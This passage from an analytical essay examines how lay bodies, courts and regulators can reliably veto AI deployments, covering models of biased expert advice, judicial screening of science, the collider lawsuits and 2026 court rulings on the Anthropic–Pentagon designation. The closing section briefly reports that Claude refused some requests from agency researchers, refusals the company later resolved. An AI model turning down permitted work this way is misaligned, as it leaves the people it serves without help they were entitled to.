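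Other philosophers doubt that expert judgement deserves so much trust. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts judging under uncertainty do little better than novices or chance, and are prone to much the same cognitive biases. This objection has more force against forecasts of how AI will change society than against a report that a particular attack worked on a particular model. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* criticises Goldman's approach on different grounds, but agrees with him that laypeople have very little chance of settling the disputed question themselves.

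### What an interested adviser will reveal

Goldman's novice takes the experts' statements as given. But an adviser who knows that a decision depends on her advice may choose what to say with that in mind. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this situation. An informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. Economists call such a message *cheap talk* if sending it has no direct effect on the sender's payoff and the receiver cannot verify it.

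Crawford and Sobel's main example can be retold with a ministry that must decide how many people may use a new model in its first year. The ministry wants the number that is best for the public, which it thinks is equally likely to be anything from zero to 1 million. The company knows that number but always wants 100,000 more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the number chosen and the number it prefers.

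If the ministry believed whatever the company told it, the company would add 100,000 to the true number. The ministry would expect this and subtract 100,000, so the company would add 200,000, and so on. The ministry can therefore learn nothing from a precise statement.

Vague claims can be credible even when a company wants more users than the ministry would ideally allow. Suppose only the company knows the ideal number, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 million, and the company always wants 100,000 more. It tells the ministry only whether the ideal number is "small" or "large", with the boundary at 300,000. The ministry responds with the middle of each range, allowing 150,000 users after "small" and 650,000 after "large". When the ideal number is exactly 300,000, the company wants 400,000, which is halfway between these two limits. It therefore prefers to say "small" below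 the boundary and "large" above it, and has no reason to lie. With the same bias, it could not credibly use three categories. If it wanted only 20,000 extra users, it could credibly use five. If it wanted 250,000 or more extra users, nothing it said would be credible.

Crawford and Sobel prove that this pattern holds generally under standard assumptions. The adviser divides the possible facts into intervals and in effect reveals only which interval contains the truth. Advice is more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. A lay body that receives only a label such as "low risk" from a developer may therefore be getting as much as the developer can credibly tell it. Demanding a more precise figure would not help unless somebody could check it.

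The table compares the ministry's other options. The error is the root-mean-square difference between the number of users allowed and the ideal number.

| Arrangement | Typical error (users) |
|---|---|
| The ministry decides without advice | 289,000 |
| The company advises and the ministry decides | 176,000 |
| The company proposes; after a veto, nobody gets access | 126,000 |
| The company decides | 100,000 |
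| The company proposes; after a veto, 900,000 people get access | 93,000 |

Letting the company decide works well here because the company's bias is small compared with the ministry's ignorance. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, reached this conclusion for a wider class of cases. He also found that keeping a veto typically leaves whoever delegates worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

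The veto does damage by making the ministry distrust small requests. Suppose the ideal number is 50,000, so the company would like 150,000. If the ministry knew this, it would rather allow nobody, because zero is closer to 50,000. The company would therefore pretend that the ideal number was higher, and the ministry would come to distrust all small requests. In one equilibrium (a pattern in which neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour), the company asks for 400,000 whenever the ideal number is between 100,000 and 300,000. The ministry cannot tell these cases apart. Their average ideal number is 200,000, so it does equally well by accepting 400,000 or allowing nobody, and it accepts. The company gets nothing when the ideal number is below 100,000 and exactly what it wants when the number is above 300,000. The game has other equilibria, including one with a typical error of about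 103,000, but in both the veto does real harm by inflating requests.

Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, came to the opposite conclusion from Dessein. In his model, a veto is better than delegation for any feasible difference in preferences, provided that low-quality projects are likely enough and the veto deters the expert from carrying them out. A developer that expects a refusal may cancel a doubtful release before applying for permission, so the number of refusals is a poor measure of a veto's effect.

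The two results conflict largely because a veto has different consequences in each, as Mylovanov (2004) explains in *Veto-Based Delegation*. In the ministry example, Dessein's cut-off for the company's bias is one third of the distance between the fallback and the top of the range. With a fallback of zero, delegation is better up to a bias of about 333,000 users. Above that, a veto is better if the ministry is not too risk-averse. Mylovanov lets the decision-maker choose the fallback. If a vetoed company may still serve 900,000 people, a company that wants fewer asks for exactly what it wants, and the ministry accepts because the fallback would be further from the ministry's ideal. A company that wants more than 900,000 gets 900,000. In this example, no fixed set of options for the company to choose from would serve the ministry better.

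Mylovanov's result holds only if the ministry binds itself to choose between the company's proposal and the fallback. If it could trim each request by 100,000 after seeing it, it would, and the company would go back to inflating its requests. He also acknowledges that games of this kind usually have several equilibria, so a good fallback makes the good outcome possible without guaranteeing it.

When a body vetoes an AI project, the fallback is usually that nothing goes ahead. If a council refuses a permit, for example, nobody builds the data center. Mylovanov's result suggests that a body should sometimes offer standard terms as the fallback instead, such as a release with a cap on users. But the ministry example assumes that 100,000 users too many is no worse than 100,000 too few. For a model that might help someone kill thousands of people, too many users would be far worse than too few,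 and a generous fallback could be reckless.

Many lay bodies can only answer yes or no. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) studies an uninformed decision-maker who must accept or reject a project on the advice of an expert biased toward acceptance. Suppose that, among the same 100 projects, the loss from a harmful one is 99 times the benefit of a safe one, so a body without advice should block them all. Suppose also that the company can see a test score, which tends to be high for safe projects and low for harmful ones. The results below use the paper's simplest pattern of scores.

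If the company shared the body's priorities, it would recommend about 28 safe projects and 0.13 harmful ones on average, for a net benefit of about 15. If each successful project also gave the company a private gain as large as the public benefit, it would recommend weaker projects too, and about 45 safe ones and 0.38 harmful ones would go ahead. The net benefit would fall to about 7, which is still better than blocking everything, so the body should follow the advice. If the private gain were twice the public benefit, following the advice would produce a net loss of about 9, so the body should block all 100 projects, including 95 safe ones. Blocking everything becomes the better choice when the private gain exceeds about 1.5 times the public benefit.

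Below that point, the body approves whatever the company recommends, so it looks like a rubber stamp and the outcome is the same as if the company had the power to decide. Above it, the body looks obstinate. Both behaviours can be rational for people who know nothing about the project except who is recommending it. The company cannot solve this problem by promising to be more selective, because nobody can verify that it has kept the promise. An auditor who could verify it would make the company's advice usable again.

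The results change if the body has some evidence of its own. Garfagnini and colleagues compared three arrangements for a decision-maker with an independent signal about the project. Deciding after hearing the expert's recommendation was better than handing over the decision whenever her own signal was inconclusive. It was also better than requiring both to vote for the project, because an expert who knows someone else must also approve can be less careful. Even modest in-house testing therefore gives a lay body a reason to keep the decision.

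A body that keeps the decision for itself may also affect what the expert chooses to investigate. According to *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert with the power to decide learns what is best for himself and does that. If he must persuade someone else, that person gives less weight to advice based on such research, which can lead the expert to gather information that is equally useful to both. An AI company that needs a licence might therefore run more tests for public harm and fewer for customer satisfaction.

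A veto can also be justified when the adviser's wishes do not depend on the facts. For example, a start-up that will go bankrupt without a product launch wants to launch whatever its tests find. Hu and Lei show in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* that if the decision-maker is also more averse than the adviser to the risks of leaving the status quo, letting her veto any change can be the best arrangement available. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden suggest in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* that a menu of options can leave both the proposer and the holder of the veto better off than a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal. A council could, for instance, choose between two sizes of data center instead of voting on one.

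A veto improves a developer's proposals when the developer can predict what the body will reject and finds it easier to drop those projects than to exaggerate their merits. When exaggerating is easy, the veto makes the proposals less informative. A lay body can do little about the developer's motives, but it can make exaggeration harder by having someone other than the developer run the tests.

### Comprehension and consistency

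Lay bodies may also misunderstand honest evidence. US federal judges have had to deal with this problem openly since 1993, when the Supreme Court told them in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* to screen scientific testimony for reliability. The Court suggested that they ask whether a theory is testable, what its error rate is, whether it has been peer reviewed and whether scientists generally accept it.

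*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state court judges about these criteria. Most supported the role of gatekeeper, but only 5 percent clearly understood falsifiability (whether some result could prove the theory wrong) and only 4 percent clearly understood error rates. The judges gave more weight to general acceptance, which in Goldman's terms means they counted experts.

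The error-rate result is the more worrying of the two for decisions about AI. When a body learns that a model passed a safety test, it also needs to know how often dangerous models pass the same test. A judge who does not think to ask may treat a pass as proof of safety. The survey is 25 years old, though, and some judges may be able to use an idea sensibly in a real case even if they cannot define it well in an interview.

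Daubert changed how lawyers and judges treated expert evidence. *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox* describes a study by Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill, who searched reported court opinions from before and after the ruling. The likelihood that the reliability of an expert's evidence became an issue rose from 68–71 percent in the four years before the ruling to 76–89 percent in the four years after. Raloff reports in Science News that challenges to expert evidence in federal civil cases rose from about 20 a year in the early 1980s to nearly 150 by the late 1990s, while the number of cases grew by only 30 percent. Judges also became less likely to admit such evidence.

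The studies of court opinions cannot show whether judges became better at telling good science from bad as they became stricter, because nobody knows which of the excluded experts were right. Published opinions are also an unrepresentative sample of what happens in court.

Consistency is easier to measure, since a researcher can send the same file to many bodies and compare their decisions without knowing which is right. Green and colleagues (2006) did nearly this in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, when they sought ethics approval for one observational study at 43 American Veterans Affairs sites. One committee exempted the study from review, ten gave it an expedited review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Twelve committees asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants.

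Some of this variation may reflect legitimate differences in local priorities, but a committee that increases the risk it is trying to reduce has made a mistake. Such committees normally include doctors and researchers, so the study does not prove that lay membership causes inconsistency, but it does suggest that adding technical members would do little to reduce it.

Asylum judges disagree even more. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared decisions on applicants of the same nationality in the same court. Colombians in Miami had a 5 percent chance of success before one judge and an 88 percent chance before another. If the two judges received similar cases, they would have disagreed on at least 83 percent of them. These are extremes, and asylum cases depend more on an applicant's credibility than on technical evidence. But the judges applied the same legal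 definition of a refugee, so a shared legal standard may do little to make decisions consistent.

There is little evidence of this quality about AI. Researchers could usefully send the same safety evaluation to several dozen judges, legislators and citizen panels, changing one detail between copies, such as the tester's employer or the error rate. If changing the error rate did not affect their decisions, that would be a stronger reason to distrust lay vetoes than any survey of what they know about neural networks.

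### Remedies that lay bodies have tried

American federal judges can appoint their own experts instead of relying on those whom the parties hire. *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993) found that only about a fifth of the judges who answered its survey had ever done so. When judges did appoint an expert, the outcome almost always agreed with the expert's advice. An appointed expert avoids the bias that comes from working for one side, but she may in effect make the factual decision. The choice of expert then matters a great deal, and the judge has to make it before knowing much about the subject.

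In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a more elaborate solution, later known as the science court. Scientists on opposing sides of a public controversy would argue their cases and cross-examine each other. A panel of scientists from neighbouring fields, with no stake in the outcome, would then publish its findings of fact, and elected officials would decide how to act on them. In 1976 a presidential advisory task force recommended testing the idea. The governor of Minnesota offered to hold a science court on a dispute between farmers and power companies over a high-voltage line, but the two sides never agreed on the terms.

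The science court has no real record of success or failure. But its history suggests that opponents may refuse to separate facts from values when they think the separation favours the other side. Farmers who object to losing control of their land gain little from a finding that a power line will not harm their health. For AI, it might also be hard to find panel members who know the field well enough to follow the argument but have no financial ties to it.

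Courts ordinarily rely on opposing experts to counter weak expert evidence, and Goldman's point about rebuttals suggests they should help. Experiments are less encouraging. In *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors About Unreliable Expert Evidence*, Levett and Kovera (2008) found that an opposing expert made mock jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general but no better at telling a sound study from a flawed one. In the example of the 100 projects, this would correspond to rejecting more good and bad projects alike.

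A critic may be more useful for passing on evidence than for arguing against it. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears a junior official's information through a senior official with the opposite bias. By filtering the junior's reports, the senior can reduce the junior's temptation to exaggerate, so the minister may learn more than she would from the junior directly. For AI, a cautious public agency would summarise a company's evidence for the minister instead of debating the company in front of her. The result is purely theoretical and depends on the sizes of the two biases being suitable.

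Citizen juries bring members of the public together for several days to question experts and make recommendations. Cambridge, Massachusetts, used a similar citizen board in a dispute over genetic research in the 1970s. *Trading Off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports on two British juries with 36 members in total. The jurors compared more accurate AI systems that could not explain their decisions with less accurate ones that could. They preferred accuracy in health care, but in areas such as recruitment and criminal justice they valued explanations at least as much.

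The jurors could distinguish sensibly between uses without understanding how either kind of system worked. The exercise suggests that laypeople can weigh a known error rate against other values. But the jurors took the accuracy figures as given, so it provides no evidence that they could have spotted a false one.

### Conditions for a reliable lay veto

The evidence supports several conditions that an outsider could check without deciding whether any particular veto was right, but it supports some much more strongly than others.

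1. A defined trigger. The law should specify which facts justify a block, clearly enough that two people who read the same file separately will usually agree on whether those facts are present. The increase in challenges after Daubert is evidence that a stated test leads people to examine evidence harder. The survey by Gatowski and colleagues is a warning that a test helps less if the people applying it do not understand its terms.

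2. Independent measurement. Somebody other than the developer or its opponents should choose and pay the testers, who need enough access to run the system themselves. The gap between 38 percent and 5 percent in the cancer drug studies supports this condition, as do the models of biased advice, in which even a small amount of independent information changes what the body should do. Of the seven conditions, this one has the best support.

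3. Written reasons. The body should publish its estimate of the risk, the source of that estimate and the level of risk it would accept. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed experiments in which people had to justify their judgements. Participants thought more carefully if they knew in advance that they would have to explain how they reached a decision to an audience whose views they did not know. If they knew the audience's views, they tended to adopt them. A councillor who writes reasons for angry voters is in the second position, so reasons addressed to a reviewing court may do more good.

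4. Like cases treated alike. A simple check is to send some files to two panels, with the applicants' names removed, and publish how often the panels disagree. The Veterans Affairs and asylum studies show how bad the inconsistency can be when nobody checks. They do not establish that checking cures it, and a body that approved everything would pass the test perfectly.

5. Feedback on past decisions. The body should record what it expected from each project and later compare this with what happened. Goldman's argument about track records supports doing the same for its advisers. The difficulty is that a body rarely finds out whether a project it blocked would have been safe. It sees its false approvals and almost none of its false blocks, so experience may make it steadily more cautious. Small trials of some doubtful projects, or results from places that allowed them, would fill part of the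 gap.

6. A time limit. The rules should set a date for the decision and specify what happens if the body misses it. Green and colleagues waited between 52 and 798 days for approval of the same study, which is hard to justify by differences in risk. Deadlines have their own dangers, though. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found more safety problems among drugs that American regulators had approved shortly before a deadline, although staff at the regulator disputed the data. A body that runs out of time should probably be able to extend the deadline once, with published reasons.

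7. Review. Another body should be able to correct a decision in either direction, and it should look at the evidence afresh if the dispute is about facts. The support here is mainly mathematical. A reviewer who relies on the original adviser repeats the adviser's mistakes, and one who can overturn only approvals is simply an additional veto. *Refugee Roulette* also found large differences between the federal appeals courts that reviewed asylum decisions, so a right of appeal can add a lottery of its own.

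## Courts

Judges meet several of these conditions better than most lay bodies do. They apply stated tests, they usually publish reasons, and a higher court can correct them. But a judge can act only when somebody brings a case, and only on a legal ground, so she may have no power to stop a model that she is sure is dangerous. The legal ground may also have little to do with danger. For example, she may have to stop a harmless model because its developer copied books without permission.

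### How a judge stops a project

To sue in a US federal court, a plaintiff must have *standing*. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), she must face a concrete injury of her own, the defendant must be responsible for it, and a ruling in her favour must be likely to remedy it. The Supreme Court wrote in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) that a future injury must be "certainly impending", though it has sometimes accepted a substantial risk. An author whose books a company copied to train a model has standing. Someone who fears that the model will help terrorists in five years probably does not, so a court would dismiss her case without considering whether she is right.

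A full case can take years, so a plaintiff in a hurry asks for a *preliminary injunction*, which lasts until the court decides the case. The leading test comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups had won limits on the US Navy's use of sonar in training off California, because the sound can injure whales. The Supreme Court lifted the limits that the Navy had challenged, and held that a plaintiff must show four things:

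1. She is likely to win the case.
2. She is likely to suffer irreparable harm (harm that a later award of money would not make good) without the order.
3. The balance of hardships between the two sides favours her.
4. An injunction is in the public interest.

The lower court had accepted a possibility of irreparable harm, but the Supreme Court required that the harm be likely. This makes the test different from the blocking threshold described earlier, which falls as the potential loss grows. Under *Winter*, a larger loss helps the plaintiff on the third and fourth points but not on the second. If "likely" means more likely than not, a judge could not block a project that had a 10 percent chance of killing thousands of people. Judges have some room to avoid that result, for example by treating exposure to the danger as the harm.

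The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, relaxes the first requirement. A plaintiff there who raises "serious questions" can get an injunction if the balance of hardships tips sharply in her favour, but she must still show that irreparable harm is likely.

A judge can issue a *temporary restraining order* within hours, even before hearing from the other side. The order can initially last up to 14 days. According to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a hearing on a preliminary injunction can take place as little as 10 days after the defendant receives notice. Either side can appeal the injunction ruling immediately. The appeals court decides questions of law for itself but accepts the judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, so if the judge misunderstands an AI system in those first weeks, the mistake may last until the trial.

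### A small, disputed chance of catastrophe

In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator built by the European laboratory CERN under the French–Swiss border. They feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They relied on a law that requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions. The judge dismissed the case because the US role in the project was too small for the law to apply. In 2010 an appeals court agreed that the case could not proceed, because the US government's failure to produce an environmental report would not cause the destruction the men feared. Johnson points out that winning would have brought only a pause while officials wrote the report.

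Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came closer to the physics when it rejected a similar complaint in 2010. It wanted a coherent account of how the disaster could happen, and it held that a general distrust of physical theory was no substitute, however great the feared damage. Otherwise anybody could halt research by imagining a sufficiently terrible outcome. (A Philippine court took a more precautionary line in 2024 when it halted Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop discussed in a later section.)

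Johnson, a law professor, asked what a judge should do if such a case got past these obstacles. He named artificially intelligent machines among the technologies that might produce the next one. American courts rarely forbid conduct merely because it is risky, but they can. In *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.* (1946), a railway wanted to stop a coal company from removing the underground pillars that held up a Kentucky mountainside. The trial judge thought the chance of a landslide hitting a passing train was too small to justify stopping the company. The appeals court agreed that a disaster was unlikely but ruled for the railway, because a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that principle would forbid any activity that might kill someone, including running trains.

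Johnson analysed the collider under the "serious questions" version of the injunction test. The hardships are easy to compare, because a delay to physics is trivial next to the loss of the planet, so the outcome depends on whether the danger deserves to be taken seriously. Under *Winter* the plaintiffs would probably lose, since even Johnson did not think the disaster likely.

A judge cannot settle the matter by checking the calculations, and the *Daubert* criteria for screening expert evidence do not help much either. Nobody could test the plaintiffs' theory except by running the machine. General acceptance favoured CERN, but the relevant experts were particle physicists, about half of whom worldwide used CERN for their research.

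Cost-benefit analysis gives a judge whatever answer her assumptions imply. Johnson reworked a calculation that Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, had made for an older American collider. Posner put the benefits at $2.1 billion, the costs at $1.7 billion and the chance of catastrophe at one in a million over ten years. He valued a life at only $50,000, on the grounds that people demand little compensation for tiny risks, and arrived at a loss of $500 trillion from human extinction. The net benefit was then

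$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − (1/1,000,000 × $500 trillion) = −$0.1 billion

so the experiment was not worth running. Johnson raised the benefits to $3.0 billion and lowered the value of a life to $35,000, which he thought equally defensible, and got a gain of $1.1 billion. He seems to have left out Posner's doubling of the loss to allow for future generations, but with it the gain would still be about $0.95 billion.

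When Johnson counted everyone who might live in the next 5 billion years, the loss rose to nearly $4 × 10²⁴. With Posner's other figures, that would lower the risk threshold for blocking a collider from about one in 1.25 million to about one in 10 quadrillion, and no witness could tell a court whether a collider's risk is above or below that.

### Johnson's four tests

Johnson proposes that judges examine the scientists and their methods instead of the physics. A judge would consider four reasons why an assurance of safety might be wrong, and could grant an injunction based on one or more of them.

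1. Defective theory. New theories, and theories that specialists are still disputing, deserve less confidence. In 1999 physicists argued that accelerators were too weak to make black holes, until others showed in 2001 that the new collider might manage it. In 2003 the argument was that any black holes would evaporate, which a leading theorist questioned in 2004. By 2008 CERN's case relied partly on observations of white dwarf stars.

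2. Faulty work. Even if the theory is right, the data, the software or the arithmetic may be wrong.

3. Credulity and neglect. Well-meaning people can fall into groupthink or overlook warnings. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investigators concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the piece of foam that struck the shuttle.

4. Bias and influence. Experts may want the project to go ahead because of their careers or their ambitions.

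For the second test, Johnson draws on work by the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. An expert who puts the risk at one in a billion is really giving the risk on the assumption that her argument is sound. The full risk is

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster | sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster | flawed)

Suppose a judge thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

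Johnson expects scientists to object that a critic who suspects a mistake should point to it. He accepts this as a rule for debates among physicists, but not for a court deciding whether to allow something allegedly dangerous. He also concedes that if past errors were enough to discredit a safety argument, every experiment would have to stop, and frivolous objectors could halt any science too complicated for a judge to follow. He therefore proposes looking for specific warning signs, such as a recent change of theory.

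That answer does not fully work, because the tests help a judge decide how far to distrust an assurance, but not how likely a disaster is if the assurance is wrong. In the example above, if disaster were no more likely with a flawed argument than with a sound one, the risk would stay at one in a billion. The probability of disaster given a flawed argument matters more than anything else in the calculation, and nobody supplies the judge with it. The third test also looks easier in hindsight. The investigators studied NASA's culture after an accident, whereas a judge would have to recognise a dangerous culture before anything had gone wrong.

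Johnson ended up undecided about the collider, though he thought the case deserved sober consideration. The collider has since run for years without disaster, which is some evidence that it is safe but very little evidence about whether courts should use his tests.

A frontier AI model would do badly on all four tests. The theory of why large models behave as they do is young, the methods for testing them are imperfect, the developers are racing one another, and most of the people who understand the systems work for the companies that build them. A judge who required models to pass the four tests would therefore block every frontier model, without separating dangerous ones from safe ones. The tests would be more useful for comparing two developers or deciding whether to demand independent measurements. A court can also order a company to hand over internal documents and can question its engineers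 under oath. Few lay bodies have comparable powers, which are better suited to finding an ignored warning than to checking a risk estimate.

### Reviewing a regulator's decision

If Congress creates an agency that can block models, developers and campaigners will ask judges to overturn its decisions. Under one option in Anthropic's proposed framework, the agency would need a court order to act. Judges have reviewed agency decisions in environmental and nuclear cases for decades, and have disagreed about how much of the science they need to understand to do so.

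In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), makers of lead additives challenged a US Environmental Protection Agency rule that reduced the lead in petrol. The evidence that exhaust lead was harming people was suggestive but disputed. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the rule by five votes to four. The statute covered emissions that "will endanger" public health, and the majority held that the agency could act on a risk without proving actual harm. It also accepted that a less likely harm could justify regulation if it would be greater, which is the reasoning behind the blocking threshold.

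Two judges in the majority, David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal, disagreed about how courts should review technical decisions. Bazelon thought it dangerously unreliable for "technically illiterate" judges to assess scientific evidence themselves. He wanted them to check that the agency had disclosed its evidence, let critics respond and explained its decision. Leventhal answered that Congress had asked courts to review the substance of agency decisions, so judges had to learn enough technical background to tell whether the agency had reasoned sensibly.

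Suppose an AI regulator blocks a model because it scored highly on a test of biological knowledge. A judge who followed Bazelon would ask whether the regulator had published the test and answered its critics. She would catch a regulator that hid contrary evidence, but would uphold a carefully documented mistake. A judge who followed Leventhal would also ask whether a high score was evidence that the model could help someone make a weapon. She might catch the mistake, but she could also make one herself, because few judges in the survey by Gatowski and colleagues understood error rates. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court limited Bazelon's approach by holding that judges generally cannot demand procedures beyond those the law requires.

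The Supreme Court went further in the agencies' favour in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983). It upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instruction that licensing boards assume permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment. The Court wrote that judges must generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science.

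This deference would apply to an AI regulator's approvals as well as its blocks. A judge would uphold a ban based on a contested forecast of catastrophe, or a release based on a contested forecast of safety, as long as the regulator had considered the evidence and explained its decision. An appeal to such a judge therefore adds little protection against factual errors, for the same reason that a second body adds little when it relies on the first body's adviser.

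Judges defer much less to agencies on what a statute means. Under *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading themselves, though they may give weight to the agency's view, and Congress can still delegate a choice to the agency. At oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a future AI law, whose gaps she thought Congress would want experts to fill.

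If a statute let an agency block any model posing an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", a judge would probably defer to the agency on whether a particular model could help someone make a pathogen. She would decide for herself whether the phrase covers mass unemployment, unless Congress had left that choice to the agency. Some questions are partly technical and partly legal, such as whether a retrained copy of an approved model counts as a new model. A regulator's opponents will try to present technical disputes as disputes about the statute's wording, because they are more likely to win those. A legislature that wants the experts' view to prevail on such questions should say so in the statute.

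### SyRI and facial recognition in Europe

A court can sometimes decide an AI case without assessing how well the system performs. The Dutch government used SyRI (System Risk Indication) to combine official data about residents and flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil society groups sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but the government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither the judges nor the people affected could check how the system worked or whether it discriminated.

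The judges did not need to estimate SyRI's error rate because they held the government's refusal to disclose the necessary information against it. This approach works well for a lay court when one side controls the evidence, because it encourages disclosure and does not require a judge to choose between experts. However, it also condemns good systems whose owners are secretive. Owners can have honest reasons for secrecy, since people who know the indicators may be able to evade them.

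Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act involves judges before a system is used. It bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. Each member state decides whether to allow these exceptions.

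Where a state does, each use needs prior authorisation from a judge or from an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The police must submit a reasoned request. The authorising body may grant it only if it is satisfied, based on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate for one of the permitted purposes. It must also confirm that the duration, area and people targeted are limited to what is strictly necessary. In deciding, it must consider the harm that might follow without the system and the effects on people's rights. In an emergency the police may start first, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the body refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results.

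Judges already handle most of these questions when they issue search warrants. None directly concerns accuracy, which can matter a great deal. Suppose police look for one suspect among 100,000 passers-by, using a system that recognises him 90 percent of the time and wrongly matches one innocent person in 1,000. The system will produce about 100 false matches, so any given match has less than a 1 percent chance of being right. The Act limits the harm by forbidding decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on a match, but a judge weighing proportionality should still ask for the error rate.

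The judge will also normally hear only from the police. The American court that authorises foreign intelligence surveillance works similarly, and it refused 11 of almost 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. Officials may have withdrawn or improved weak applications first, so the figure does not show that the judges approved everything they were sent, but a judge who hears only one side depends heavily on that side's candour.

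### When courts remove another body's block

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon produced two court cases with opposite results. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk. Hegseth formalised the label on 3 March under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge its use under each statute in a different court.

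On 26 March, 27 days after the announcements, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026). It barred the government from enforcing Trump's directive or the designation under the first statute, and restored the parties to their positions on 27 February. Lin delayed the order's effect by seven days and required the government to report on its compliance. She set the bond, which protects a defendant if an injunction later proves wrong, at $100. Her reasons were mainly about speech and procedure. According to JURIST's *US District Judge blocks government ban on Anthropic AI*, she considered the government's conduct illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and found that officials had skipped required steps and had not produced evidence of a supply chain risk.

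Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August set aside Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she found the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. The statute concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she held that this did not describe a company enforcing the limits in its contract in good faith.

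The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld Hegseth's designation under this law by two votes to one. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter.

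| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Is a bad motive needed? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The courts also differed in how closely they examined the government's fears. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The court relied on two episodes. Claude had turned down some requests from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would breach its terms of use. Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes, and the government had dropped its claim that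 the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. These facts weaken the case for a block, but a court that asks only whether a fear is reasonable can still uphold it.

Steptoe also reports that the court resolved ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour because national security was involved. That is hard to reconcile with *Loper Bright* unless national security is an exception. If it is, a minister who presents a block on AI as a security measure will face much weaker review than a civilian regulator with the same evidence.

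Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to reach an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product. Seventeen former national security officials later criticized the procedure in a brief covered by MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that Hegseth had announced the decision four days before he made the formal determination, so the reasons came after the conclusion. According to Anthropic's petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority considered any procedural failings harmless because a proper process would not have changed the result. That reasoning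 makes a breach of procedure easier to excuse when an official has firmly made up his mind.

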